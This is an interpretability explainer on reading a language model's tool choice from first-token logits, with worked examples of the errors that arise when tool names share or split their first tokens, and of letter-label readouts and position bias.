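# Reading a language model's tool choice when tool names split into several tokens

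## How a tool choice is read from next-token scores

In tool calling, a large language model uses outside programs. A developer lists the available programs in the prompt (a weather service, a calculator, a booking system), the model writes the name of one and its arguments, and ordinary software reads that text and runs the program. Some of these programs send messages or issue refunds, so a wrong choice can do real damage. That is one reason researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output, want to know which tool a model will call before it writes the call.

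A common way to read a language model's tool choice is to compare its scores for the next token. The model computes these scores anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. If the first token of one tool's name scores higher than the first tokens of the others, the researcher takes that tool to be the model's choice.

### How text becomes tokens

The pieces are called tokens. Each is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Different models' tokenizers split the same text differently, and the results can look odd. Llama 3.1 70B needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, a paper presenting a browser tool for looking inside language models.

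Whether a word gets its own token depends mostly on how often it occurs. Byte-pair encoding, the method behind GPT-2's vocabulary, starts from single bytes and finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large body of text. It merges them into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary, and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. The word "get" is common in both English prose and program code, so it forms early, but "get_weather" is far too rare to get its own token. Many tokenizers also split text where letters meet punctuation before merging, which prevents "get" from joining what follows it. The tool name therefore becomes "get" plus one or more further tokens, perhaps "_weather", or "_" and "weather".

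A tool name's tokens also depend on the text around it. A word with a space in front of it is usually a different token from the same word without one, so a researcher has to tokenize the name in the exact place where it will appear in the call. Mistral's documentation page *Tool Calling* shows that this spacing can vary between formats. It prints the same calculator call for several of the company's tokenizers, and the older ones put a space after the marker that opens the call, while the newer one, Tekken, leaves it out.

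### One call from prompt to name

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used requests like "What is the weather in Tokyo?" with a list of 15 tools, including get_weather, search, send_email and translate. Their prompt contains the tool list, then the request, then the beginning of the model's answer, which consists of opening braces, the key "tool", a colon and a quotation mark. Only a tool name makes sense after that quotation mark, which is the last token of the prompt. Its position is the decision position, from which the model predicts the first token of the name.

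At each position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state (researchers also call it the residual stream). It begins as a vector that represents the token at that position. A stack of layers then adds to it, one after another. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on the position by itself. Attention is how the request about Tokyo and the list of tools come to affect the state at the quotation mark. Since every layer only adds, the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, can write the final state as a plain sum of the starting vector $x$ and the contributions of the $L$ layers:

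$$h_L = x + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta h_\ell$$

In the largest GPT-2 this vector has 1,600 entries and there are 48 layers.

The model then has to turn the 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores. It normalizes the final state (a rescaling) and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row $w_v$ for token $v$ is that token's output direction: the further the state points along it, the higher the token scores. The score is the logit,

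$$z_v = w_v \cdot h_L,$$

where $h_L$ stands for the state after normalization. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The software around the model picks the token with the highest probability, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it picks "get", it appends "get" to the text and runs the model again to predict the next token, and so on until the closing quotation mark. Each run produces one token, so the scores at the decision position are scores for first tokens, and the "weather" part of the name gets its own score only in a later run.

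### Looking inside the run

Researchers have three standard ways of tracing a next-token score back into the network, and all three appear repeatedly in work on tool choice.

The logit lens is the simplest. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, by applying GPT-2's final step to the hidden state after an earlier layer $\ell$, as if the model had to stop there:

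$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix and $z^{(\ell)}$ is the list of token scores at that layer. In GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses, the middle layers a decent guess, and the late layers a refined one. But when the right continuation was to repeat the word "plasma" from the previous sentence, that word ranked first only in the very last layers. From the start, nostalgebraist warned that the states probably contain information that no list of token scores would show. A token that ranks first at layer 10 can also be misleading, because a later layer can overwrite it.

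Direct logit attribution asks which parts of the network produced the score. The final state is a sum and the logit is a dot product, so the logit is a sum as well:

$$z_v = w_v \cdot x + \sum_c w_v \cdot \Delta h_c$$

Here $c$ runs over the attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit of token $v$. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) applies this to the first generated token, read at the last position of the prompt, which is the setting of a tool call. Another version, *DePass* (2025), divides the final state among the prompt tokens, so each gets a share of the logit.

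The sum is this simple only if we ignore the normalization step. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) raises a worse problem, which affects much published work. Some components affect the output mainly by feeding later components. Multiplying their output directly by the output matrix measures a side effect, so the reading can be plausible but illusory.

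Activation patching avoids that trap by changing something and watching what happens. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on a similar target prompt and overwrites one state with the saved one:

$$h_q^{(\ell)}(\text{target}) \leftarrow h_q^{(\ell)}(\text{source})$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $q$ is the position, and everything after that point runs as normal. If the source is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the target is "The Colosseum is in", and the patched run answers "Paris", then the copied state was enough to change the answer.

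Copying a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is sufficient, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary, and the two tests can give different answers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical circuit that needs both "Nobel" and "Peace" to produce "Prize". If both words are replaced with random ones, restoring only one of them doesn't bring back the completion, so neither is sufficient alone. But corrupting either word in the intact prompt breaks the completion, so both are necessary.

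Measuring the effect of a patch also requires a number for how far the output moved. Tool-calling research often uses a first-token score for this too. Wu and colleagues swapped the output of single attention heads between requests for different tools and measured how much the score of the original tool's first token changed. Two heads in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had the largest effects.

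### Why researchers compare two logits

The obvious yardstick is the probability of the right token. Interpretability researchers mostly prefer the logit contrast, the logit of one candidate minus the logit of another, and the reason starts with a line of algebra. Take the logarithm of the softmax for two tokens $a$ and $b$ and subtract:

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = \Big(z_a - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}\Big) - \Big(z_b - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}\Big) = z_a - z_b$$

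The sum over the vocabulary is the same in both terms, so it cancels. The contrast is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and no other token affects it.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2 for "get", 0 for "search" and 0 for the third. Their probabilities are about 79%, 11% and 11%. If the third token's logit rises to 4, "get" falls to 12% and "search" to under 2%, but "get" is still 7.4 times as likely as "search" and the contrast between their logits is still 2. This stability is useful for finding which of two tools the model favours, but the contrast doesn't show that most of the probability has moved to another token.

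Heimersheim and Nanda give several further reasons for using the contrast. It ignores anything that raises both candidates equally. In their example, where the model chooses between the names Mary and John, a component that signals "a name comes next" raises both logits and leaves the contrast unchanged. The contrast is also close to linear in the hidden state. It corresponds to the single direction $w_a - w_b$, so a component that adds 1 to the contrast does so whatever the other components have done. The effect on probability, however, depends on the starting point. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Near certainty, the probability hardly changes even if the logit keeps rising. Counting right and wrong answers is cruder still, since it gives all the credit to whichever component happens to change the answer from wrong to right.

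The choice between probability and logit difference can change what an experiment appears to find. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 XL on factual questions and scored the same patches with both metrics. The last token of the question's subject appeared much more important with probability, where the reported ratio for that position was 4.33, than with the logit difference, where it was 1.22.

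*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a paper on multiple-choice questions, points out that logits also make it easier to see when a component pushes an answer down. This shows up as a low logit, whereas the answer's probability may already be near zero, with little room to drop. The paper still reports both logits and probabilities because each contains information the other lacks.

As Heimersheim and Nanda note in their guide, the contrast can rise either because the right answer gains or because the wrong answer loses. A patch that damages the model will flatten its predictions, so if the wrong answer started out ahead, the contrast improves even though the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately and using several metrics, which takes little compute. They trust the logit difference most where the metrics disagree.

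### Whether to call, and which tool

A model with tools available chooses whether to answer in ordinary text or call a tool and, if it calls one, which tool. Researchers read these two choices at different places.

The first decision, whether to call a tool, can be read from a single token. Models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family begin their response with a special one-token marker exactly when they call a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of coding requests for Qwen3-8B that differ in one verb. The model calls the tool when the verb is one like "write" and answers in text when it is one like "discuss". They kept only pairs that behaved this way. When they copied the layer 24 hidden state at the last prompt position from the tool-calling request into the other request, the marker became the top prediction in every held-out pair.

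Gong and colleagues also report the marker's raw logit, which averages 32.28 with the first kind of verb and 25.11 with the second. A raw logit is unreliable on its own, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output unchanged. Subtracting a "no call" logit would cancel that shared amount, but no single token represents "no call", since a text answer can begin with almost any word. The flips in the top prediction are therefore stronger evidence than the raw logits.

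To read the second decision, which tool to call, the researcher needs the scores at the tool's name. In Mistral's format, the name comes several tokens after the marker, following a bracket, a brace and the key "name". Wu and colleagues write the opening of the call into the prompt, so the model doesn't generate those tokens. This also settles the first decision, so their scores show which tool the model would name if it had to call one. A model can give get_weather a much higher score than search under that condition, yet answer in plain text when the prompt doesn't include the opening of a call.

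Both kinds of reading rest on the assumption that one token stands for one decision. The lens ranks tokens, attribution splits a token's logit, and a patching score usually tracks one token or a pair. When Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to philosophy students, they found that it works best on prompts whose continuation is a single predictable token. Qwen3's call marker meets the assumption because its developers gave it its own entry in the vocabulary. Nobody does this for tool names, which developers make up as they go, and a name that splits into several tokens can break the assumption. For example, four of the 15 tools in Wu and colleagues' list begin with the token "get".

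## What goes wrong when a tool name begins with a common fragment

Those four tools are get_weather, get_news, get_stock_price and get_directions. After the opening quotation mark, a model can begin any of them with the token "get", so a high score for "get" only means that "get" probably comes next. A researcher who reads it as a score for get_weather overestimates that tool's probability by the combined probability of the other three tools and anything else that starts with "get". Whether the error matters depends on the request and on what the researcher wants to know.

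### What the probability of "get" contains

A language model assigns a probability to every complete text it could write after a prompt. The probability that the text begins with "get" is the total for all the complete texts that begin with "get". *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) defines this quantity, the prefix probability, as a sum:

$$p(g) = \sum_{y \text{ begins with } g} P(y)$$

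Here $g$ is the first token and $y$ runs over complete texts. The probability of a complete text is the product of its next-token probabilities, and at each step the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. So adding up the probabilities of all complete texts that begin with "get" gives the probability of "get" at the decision position, even though the model computes that probability before those of the tokens that follow.

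In a tool call, a text that begins with "get" can contain the name the researcher cares about, the name of another listed tool, or something that isn't a listed name at all. The sum therefore splits into three terms:

$$p(g) = P(a) + \sum_{t \neq a} P(t) + N_g$$

$P(a)$ is the probability of the named tool, the middle sum covers the other listed tools whose names begin with $g$, and $N_g$ is the probability of everything else that begins with $g$.

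$P(a)$ has to include the closing quotation mark. Without it, the probability of get_news would also include the probability of a tool called get_news_archive. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had the same problem with numbers in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*. They asked models to choose an amount from 0 to 30, and some tokenizers split "20" into "2" and "0". They counted "2" as the answer only if the model stopped there, since otherwise the probability of "2" would have included the probability of "20".

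$N_g$ includes names the model can invent, such as get_forecast, that aren't on the tool list. Choosing candidates with different first tokens removes the middle sum but leaves $N_g$. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) asked models to label claims SUPPORTS or REFUTES, which their tokenizer splits into "S" + "UPPORT" + "S" and "REF" + "UTES". The first tokens differ, but "S" can begin far more words than "REF", so comparing only the first tokens could favour SUPPORTS for reasons unrelated to the claim. They avoided this by scoring all the tokens of each label.

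### The error in the logit contrast

Suppose we want to compare get_weather ($a$, with first token $g$) with search ($b$, with first token $s$). The logit contrast equals the log of the ratio of the two first-token probabilities, so we can put the sums into it:

$$z_g - z_s = \log\frac{p(g)}{p(s)} = \log\frac{P(a) + R_a}{P(b) + R_b}$$

$R_a$ is everything other than $a$ that begins with the same token as $a$, namely the other tools that share that token plus $N_g$. $R_b$ is defined the same way for $b$.

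The error is easier to see if we write $q_a = P(a)/p(g)$ for the share of the probability of "get" that belongs to get_weather. This is also the probability that the model finishes the name as get_weather once it has written "get", because a conditional probability is the ratio of two prefix probabilities, as *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) sets out. The contrast then becomes

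$$z_g - z_s = \log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} - \log q_a + \log q_b$$

The first term on the right is the comparison the researcher wants, and the other two are the error. If nothing except the search tool begins with "search", then $q_b = 1$, its logarithm is zero, and the error is $-\log q_a$. This is never negative, so the contrast can only err in favor of get_weather. If get_weather accounts for half the probability of "get", the error is 0.69, and if it accounts for a tenth, the error is 2.30. If other text also begins with "search", the two error terms partly cancel, and the net error can favor either tool.

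For a plain request, the error may be small. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, a model that has written "get" is unlikely to continue with get_news. Wu and colleagues found that when any of the eight larger models in their main experiments began its answer to a request for a get_ tool with "get", it always completed the right name. But because they always took the highest-scoring token, this shows only that the right ending was the most likely one, not that $q_a$ was close to 1.

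An invented example shows what happens when the request is less clear. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the complete names:

| What the model writes | First token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| get_weather | get | 0.20 |
| get_news | get | 0.15 |
| get_stock_price | get | 0.10 |
| search | search | 0.35 |
| anything else | other tokens | 0.20 |

The first token "get" has probability 0.45, so its contrast with "search" is $\ln(0.45/0.35) = +0.25$. The contrast between the complete names get_weather and search is $\ln(0.20/0.35) = -0.56$. The first-token reading makes get_weather look about 1.3 times as likely as search, when it is only a bit more than half as likely. The two contrasts differ by 0.81, which matches the formula's $-\ln(0.20/0.45)$.

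The same problem occurs outside tool choice. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives an example in which the model must choose among four endings for a sentence. Three begin with "is" (such as "is holding a rubik's cube") and the fourth begins with "starts". Comparing the scores of "is" and "starts" therefore compares three endings pooled together with one, regardless of what the endings mean.

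### Which decision the score describes

Whether the reading of +0.25 is wrong depends on how we define the model's decision, and three reasonable definitions give different answers in the example.

The simplest definition of the model's choice is the call it writes. Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable next token, the model writes "get" because 0.45 is greater than 0.35. After "get", the probability is 44% for get_weather, 33% for get_news and 22% for get_stock_price, so the model writes get_weather. The sign of the first-token contrast correctly predicted that the call would not be search, but the contrast couldn't have predicted which get_ tool the model would call.

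If the software samples at random instead, the model has some probability of calling each tool. Over many runs, it calls search 35% of the time and get_weather 20%. The first-token contrast would mislead a reader into thinking the model calls get_weather more often.

Developers can also change these frequencies with a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely token at each step even more likely. In the example, if the token after "get" settles which tool it is, the model calls get_weather 0.91 times as often as search at a temperature of 0.5, and 1.13 times as often at 0.4. So which of two tools the model calls more often can depend on a setting outside the model.

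The last definition is the most probable complete name, here search at 0.35. Greedy decoding misses it because it picks "get" before comparing complete names.

I don't think any of these is the one true decision, but they shouldn't be mixed up.

The greedy call differs from the most probable name partly because of how the tokenizer splits the names. If the tokenizer gave each of the three get_ names a single token and the probabilities of the complete names stayed the same, greedy decoding would pick search. The first token is a reasonable starting point for predicting the call in a system that decodes greedily, but it is not enough to establish which tool the model favours or how often a system that samples will issue a refund.

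### Comparing two prompts

Researchers usually care less about a single contrast than about how it changes, for example when they reword a request or edit a hidden state. It would be convenient if the error were the same before and after, because it would then cancel. If the comparator keeps the same probability and has its first token to itself, the change in the measured contrast is

$$\Delta(z_g - z_s) = \Delta \log P(a) - \Delta \log q_a$$

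So the error cancels only if get_weather keeps the same share of the probability of "get". Three invented prompts, each with a probability of 0.30 for search, show how badly this can fail.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_weather | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| other text beginning with "get" | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| search | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| everything else | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
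| contrast from first tokens | −0.405 | −0.223 | +0.288 |
| contrast from complete names | −2.708 | −1.609 | −2.708 |

Between prompts 1 and 2, the probability of get_weather triples, so its log probability rises by $\ln 3 = 1.10$. The first-token contrast rises by only $\ln(0.24/0.20) = 0.18$, because the first token's probability also includes a constant 0.18 from other continuations of the same fragment. Between prompts 1 and 3, the probability of get_weather doesn't change, yet the first-token contrast rises by $\ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.69$. A researcher with only the first-token numbers would conclude that prompt 3 had a much larger effect on get_weather than prompt 2.

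For small changes, the measured movement is a weighted average:

$$\Delta \log p(g) \approx q_a \, \Delta \log P(a) + (1 - q_a) \, \Delta \log R_a$$

In prompt 1, get_weather has a tenth of the probability of "get". The measurement therefore reflects about a tenth of any small log change in get_weather and nine tenths of any such change in everything else that begins with "get". It can even have the wrong sign. If get_weather falls from 0.02 to 0.01 while the rest rises from 0.18 to 0.39, the measured contrast rises by 0.69 although the true contrast falls by 0.69. An experimenter could cause something like this by accident by adding another get_ tool to the list in only one condition.

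### Patching scores

Activation patching turns such changes into a score for each part of the network: the share of the gap between a working ("clean") run and a broken ("corrupted") one that the copied state restores. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the standard formula on a small Qwen3 model:

$$\text{score} = \frac{C_{\text{patched}} - C_{\text{corrupted}}}{C_{\text{clean}} - C_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

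$C$ is the logit contrast between the two answers. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

If the two answers are get_weather and get_news, both start with the token "get", so $C$ is the logit of "get" minus itself. $C$ is then zero in all three runs, and the score is zero divided by zero.

An error that stops the program at this point is useful because it alerts the researcher to the problem. Some code prevents the error. For example, the code in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies how a model picks between two names, replaces a zero denominator with 1. This is a sensible way to stop one odd example from ruining a run, but with two get_ tools it would give a score of 0 to every component in the network, and the researcher might conclude that none of them affects the choice.

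Small denominators are also a problem because they inflate noise in the numerator. Wu and colleagues excluded pairs whose original logit gap was below one, leaving 16 to 24 pairs per model. The same cutoff would remove any pair with a shared first token. Replacing the contrast with the log-probability of one answer, which *Temporal Preference Concepts* also reports, has limited benefit. The log-probability of "get" doesn't cancel exactly, but it may be near its maximum on both a weather prompt and a news prompt, which makes the denominator tiny again.

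If the tools have different first tokens, the score can be computed but may overstate how much of the tool choice a component carries. Suppose the clean prompt leads to get_weather and the corrupted one to search. Patching a component that carries only "use one of the get_ tools" can bring the score to 1, even though the component contains nothing about weather. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a similar overcount in a task where the model must find the largest of several numbers. One of its measures counts a patch as successful if the first token the model writes is the leading digit of the expected number, so it also counts mixed answers that start with the right digit but continue incorrectly. For its ablations (experiments that disable part of the network), the paper uses a stricter measure and lets the model write out the number.

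Wu and colleagues point out that an edit to the last layer at the decision position changes only the first token's scores, since the model computes all later tokens from the unedited prompt. If a researcher edits that layer to push a weather request towards get_news, the edit raises the score of "get", which the model was going to write anyway, and the model still calls get_weather. A measure based on the first token would count this as a success. Edits at earlier layers can affect the rest of the name, because later positions can attend to the edited state.

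### Direct logit attribution

All the get_ tools have the same first token and so the same output direction, $w_{\text{get}}$. In direct logit attribution, a component that adds 2 to the logit of "get" therefore adds 2 to the apparent support for each of get_weather, get_news, get_stock_price and get_directions.

To compare two tools, the method uses the difference between their output directions. For get_weather and search, this is $w_{\text{get}} - w_{\text{search}}$, which can show that a component favours the get_ family. For two get_ tools, it is a vector of zeros, so every component scores zero. Wu and colleagues excluded such pairs from their comparisons of output directions. Their four get_ tools account for 12 of the 210 ordered pairs. A component might still distinguish weather from news at the decision position, but only in directions that don't affect the score of "get", so attribution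 to that token would miss it.

The arithmetic can be very accurate. Wu and colleagues used it to explain why copying in the output of the last feed-forward layer moved the contrast in the wrong direction. Multiplying the change in that output by the difference between the two output directions gave a median of 98% of the measured effect in Gemma 3 4B and 100% in Qwen 3 4B. They concluded that the layer lowers the score of the tool the model is about to name, and noted that earlier research had found late neurons that lower the score of whichever token is most likely. If those neurons are responsible, the effect applies to tokens in general and may have little to do with tools. In either case, the attribution is correct for the token's logit.

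### The logit lens

The derivation doesn't carry over to the logit lens at intermediate layers, because the lens gives the model's real next-token probabilities only at the final layer. The lens values at layer 10 are positive and add up to one, but the model never generates text directly from its layer 10 state, so there are no continuations whose probabilities could add up to the value for "get". If the lens gives "get" 0.45 at that layer, we can't split it into 0.20 for get_weather and 0.25 for the rest, and we can't correct it by subtracting a share for the other tools.

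The four get_ tools still share an output direction, so the lens gives them all the same score at every layer, even if a middle layer has already selected the weather tool. nostalgebraist warned that some information would not appear in any list of token scores, and the difference between two get_ tools could be part of it.

The meaning of a middle-layer score for "get" is also unclear. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) breaks lens scores into smaller features. In one example, the prediction changes from "city" to "Paris". When "Paris" first ranks top, features for France and for major cities support it. At a later layer, a group of features for the spelling "par" is prominent. A rise in "get" could likewise come from the idea of fetching something or from the letters, and neither is specific to the weather.

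### When one name has several first tokens

A name's first token can also collect too little probability, because a model can sometimes begin the same name with different tokens. It might put a space in front, start with a capital letter or split the text differently. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) describes a program that restricts what a model can write. The program had to allow for both "Hello" and "Hel" followed by "lo", as well as tokens that combine an opening quotation mark with the text after it, such as one token for the mark and "London".

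If $U_a$ is the probability that the model writes tool $a$ with a different first token from the one the researcher reads, and $P(a)$ now covers every way of writing it, then

$$p(g) = P(a) - U_a + R_a$$

$R_a$ is the overcount and $U_a$ the undercount. They have opposite signs, so they can cancel by luck.

To see the undercount in the first example, suppose 0.15 of the 0.20 on other tokens is on search with a space in front. Search then has a total probability of 0.50, and the true contrast between get_weather and search is $\ln(0.20/0.50) = -0.92$. The first-token contrast is still +0.25.

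Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in multiple-choice tests, described in *Surface Form Competition*. Different strings for the same idea, such as "computer" and "PC", divide the probability between them, so the correct answer can lose. With tool calls, however, synonyms count as failed calls, because software that expects get_weather won't run fetch_weather. Whether "Get_weather" counts as the same name depends on whether the software ignores capitals.

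*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that if the probability outside the answer choices is smaller than the gap between the top two, it can't change which choice wins. In the example, the gap between "get" and "search" is 0.10 and the outside probability is 0.20, so this result doesn't rule out a different winner.

Researchers can also check coverage, the share of probability that falls on the candidate set. Coverage is 0.80 in the example. Montero-Porras and colleagues flagged cases with coverage below 0.90 and left them out of analyses that needed the full distribution.

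High coverage doesn't prevent the overcount, though. If get_weather has a probability of 0.01, get_news 0.64 and search 0.35, coverage is perfect, but the first-token contrast still ranks get_weather well above search.

A merged quotation mark causes a further problem when the prompt already ends with the mark, as it does in Wu and colleagues' experiments. If the vocabulary has one token for the mark plus "search", the model will rarely have seen the bare mark followed by "search" in training, because the tokenizer would have merged them. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) studies this partial token problem. When a prompt stops partway through a token, the model gives an unexpectedly low probability to the rest of it. In code, for instance, a model may fail to write a colon after a closing bracket because the two usually form one token. In Chinese text, the paper found that the probability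 of the correct next token fell by four orders of magnitude.

If the tokenizer merges the opening quotation mark with "search" but not with "get", the score of "search" drops for a reason unrelated to the request. Adding up the scores of alternative first tokens won't fix this, because the prompt already contains the quotation mark and the model can no longer write the merged token.

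## The case for keeping the first token and choosing the names to suit it

A researcher whose tool list has four names beginning with "get" can keep reading the first token and change the names instead. Suppose each option has a token of its own, which the model never uses at that point to begin anything else. Then the overcount and the undercount are both zero, and the contrast between two first tokens is exactly the one the researcher wants:

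$$z_a - z_b = \log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

A single run of the model gives this contrast for every pair of options, or 105 pairs for 15 tools. Each option has its own output direction, so direct logit attribution can distinguish any two of them, and patching scores avoid the zero denominator produced by two tools whose names start with get_. Greedy decoding also picks the most probable name, because choosing an option takes only one step. Gong and colleagues call a single-token prediction "the natural target" for patching and attribution, which seems right for the current methods.

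Researchers can make the first token enough to identify the model's choice by using a special token for the call, letters that stand for the tools, or names chosen for how they tokenize. Each option changes the task, sometimes in ways that matter.

### A dedicated token for the call

Qwen3's call marker comes closest to the ideal because it begins only tool calls. Gong and colleagues used 300 of their 500 verb pairs to study Qwen3-8B and kept the other 200 for testing. Every prompt offers the model one tool, which writes a file. The verbs that lead to a call are add, build, complete, save and write. The model answers in text when the verb is discuss, explore, inspect, review or study.

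To find the layer 24 state that restores the call on 100% of the held-out prompts, they had patched one layer and one position at a time. In the earlier layers the copy worked at the verb, and in the later ones at the last prompt token. They then took the difference between the paired prompts' hidden states at layer 24, averaged it over the 300 training pairs, and called the result the tool-call vector. Adding or subtracting it had these effects on the held-out prompts:

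| Edit at layer 24 | Prompts with a call, before and after | Marker's average logit, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| add the vector to "discuss"-type requests | 0% → 100% | 25.11 → 32.50 |
| subtract it from "write"-type requests | 100% → 0% | 32.28 → 24.80 |

The original gap between the two kinds of request is 7.17, so adding the vector moves the logit by 103% of the gap and subtracting it by 104%. But some of the effect on calls does not depend on the vector's direction. In a control with a separate set of prompts, adding a random vector of the same length at layer 24 produced calls on 18.7% of the "discuss"-type requests.

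Attribution needed no adaptation because the target is one token. It identified three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 that add more to the marker's logit when the request leads to a call. Gong and colleagues also patched single components, and copying in the output of layer 34's feed-forward block made the model call the tool on 41% of the held-out "discuss"-type prompts. They repeated the main patching experiment on seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, using each family's own marker, and restored the call on 93.5% to 100% of prompts.

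All of this measures only whether the model calls a tool. Gong and colleagues say they didn't evaluate which tool it chooses, and their main prompts included only one.

The marker's score also depends on what the prompt tells the model about format. With neutral verbs such as "handle", the marker's average probability was 0.85. Without the text that shows how to write a call, that average fell below one in a million. A low score can therefore mean that the prompt gave the model no reason to write a call in that format, even if the model would use the tool under other instructions.

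Giving every tool its own special token would also make the choice of tool readable. But the developer would have to train the model to use those tokens, so the experiment would be about a model that learned its tools in advance, whereas most tool-calling systems introduce the tools in the prompt.

### Letters in place of names

Letters can label the tools without adding tokens to the model's vocabulary. The researcher lists the tools in the prompt as A, B, C and so on, asks the model for a letter, and compares the letters' scores.

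Kong (2026), in *Omni-JEV*, uses this kind of readout for a voice assistant that must decide, when a user speaks, whether to listen, start a response, continue one, stop, or recover one that the user interrupted. The letters A to E label positions in the list of actions, and Kong shuffles the actions during training so that no letter keeps a fixed meaning. Each letter is a single token at the point where the answer begins. The software applies the softmax to the five letters' logits alone and maps the result back to the actions. One trained version chose the labelled action on 96.55% of the text examples and 84.08% of the audio examples.

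Kong fine-tuned the model for exactly this readout, so these figures aren't evidence that an ordinary model's letter scores are as good. Because a softmax over five tokens always sums to one, it also hides coverage, the share of the model's total probability that those tokens hold. Five letters that hold 1% between them can give the same reading as five that hold 99%. Training doesn't correct this, because the loss uses only the five renormalized probabilities. Kong also cautions that shuffling the letters in training doesn't by itself establish that the model ignores their order.

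Letters work well with the standard methods. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* patched hidden states between versions of the same question in which the right answer had different letters. In Olmo 7B Instruct, copying the last token's state after layer 24 was enough to switch the letter the model chose, and the logit lens showed that letter's score rising over the following layers.

But the state that the patch copied held the letter, not the colour. If "yellow" is option B in the source prompt and option A in the target prompt, the patched model answers B, although B now stands for another colour. A researcher who did this with a lettered list of tools might be studying how the model passes on a letter after it has already picked the tool.

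*Answer, Assemble, Ace* calls the extra step of matching an answer to its letter "symbol binding". It isolated this step with questions that contain their own answer, such as a prompt stating that corn is yellow and asking what colour corn is. Every model could write the colour, but some couldn't reliably give its letter. Unusual letters caused more trouble. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the hidden states of some models first favoured A to D and switched to the printed letters only in late layers. In those models, a logit lens tracking Q, Z, R and X would show the choice only in late layers, possibly after the model had made it.

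### Preferences for letters and positions

Models also favour certain letters and list positions regardless of what the options are. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier research that found stronger preferences for particular letter tokens than for positions, and other research that found a lean towards "A" across 43 models even with the options in random order. The overcount could explain part of that lean, since "A" is also a word that can begin an ordinary sentence. The preferences differ between models, so no single correction fits them all. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, found almost no such preference in GPT-4o, while Llama 3.3 appeared to favour the second option.

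More recent models still have the problem. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy depends on which label the right answer has, though less so in mid-sized models such as Qwen3-32B. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the effect in almost all of them, but it also makes a choice harder to read, because the model may settle on an option in its written reasoning long before it reaches the letter.

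The bias can also grow when the contrast is close to zero, where a small shift changes the reading. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared options ordered ABCD with options ordered DCBA. The models spread their answers about as they should have on easy questions, but their preferences became stronger as the questions got harder.

Swapping the options removes much of this. Suppose a letter's logit is the support $s$ for its tool plus a bonus $b$ for the letter and its place in the list. If tool 1 is at A and tool 2 at B, and then they trade places, the contrasts in favour of tool 1 are

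$$c_1 = (s_1 - s_2) + (b_A - b_B), \qquad c_2 = (s_1 - s_2) - (b_A - b_B).$$

The average of the two readings is $s_1 - s_2$, which is what the researcher wants, and half their difference is the bias. With readings of +1.5 and −0.5, tool 1 leads by 0.5 and the letter A adds 1.0. The calculation assumes that A adds the same amount whichever tool has it. It also needs a second run of the model, and with 15 tools it takes 15 runs to put each tool in every place once, which loses the advantage of needing only a single run.

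### The space before the letter

Even when the letters are fixed, the researcher has to decide which token counts as the letter. If a prompt ends with "Answer:", the model's next token usually contains both a space and the letter. If the prompt already includes the space after the colon, the next token is the letter alone. In Llama 3.1, " D" with the space and "D" without it are separate vocabulary entries, numbers 423 and 35.

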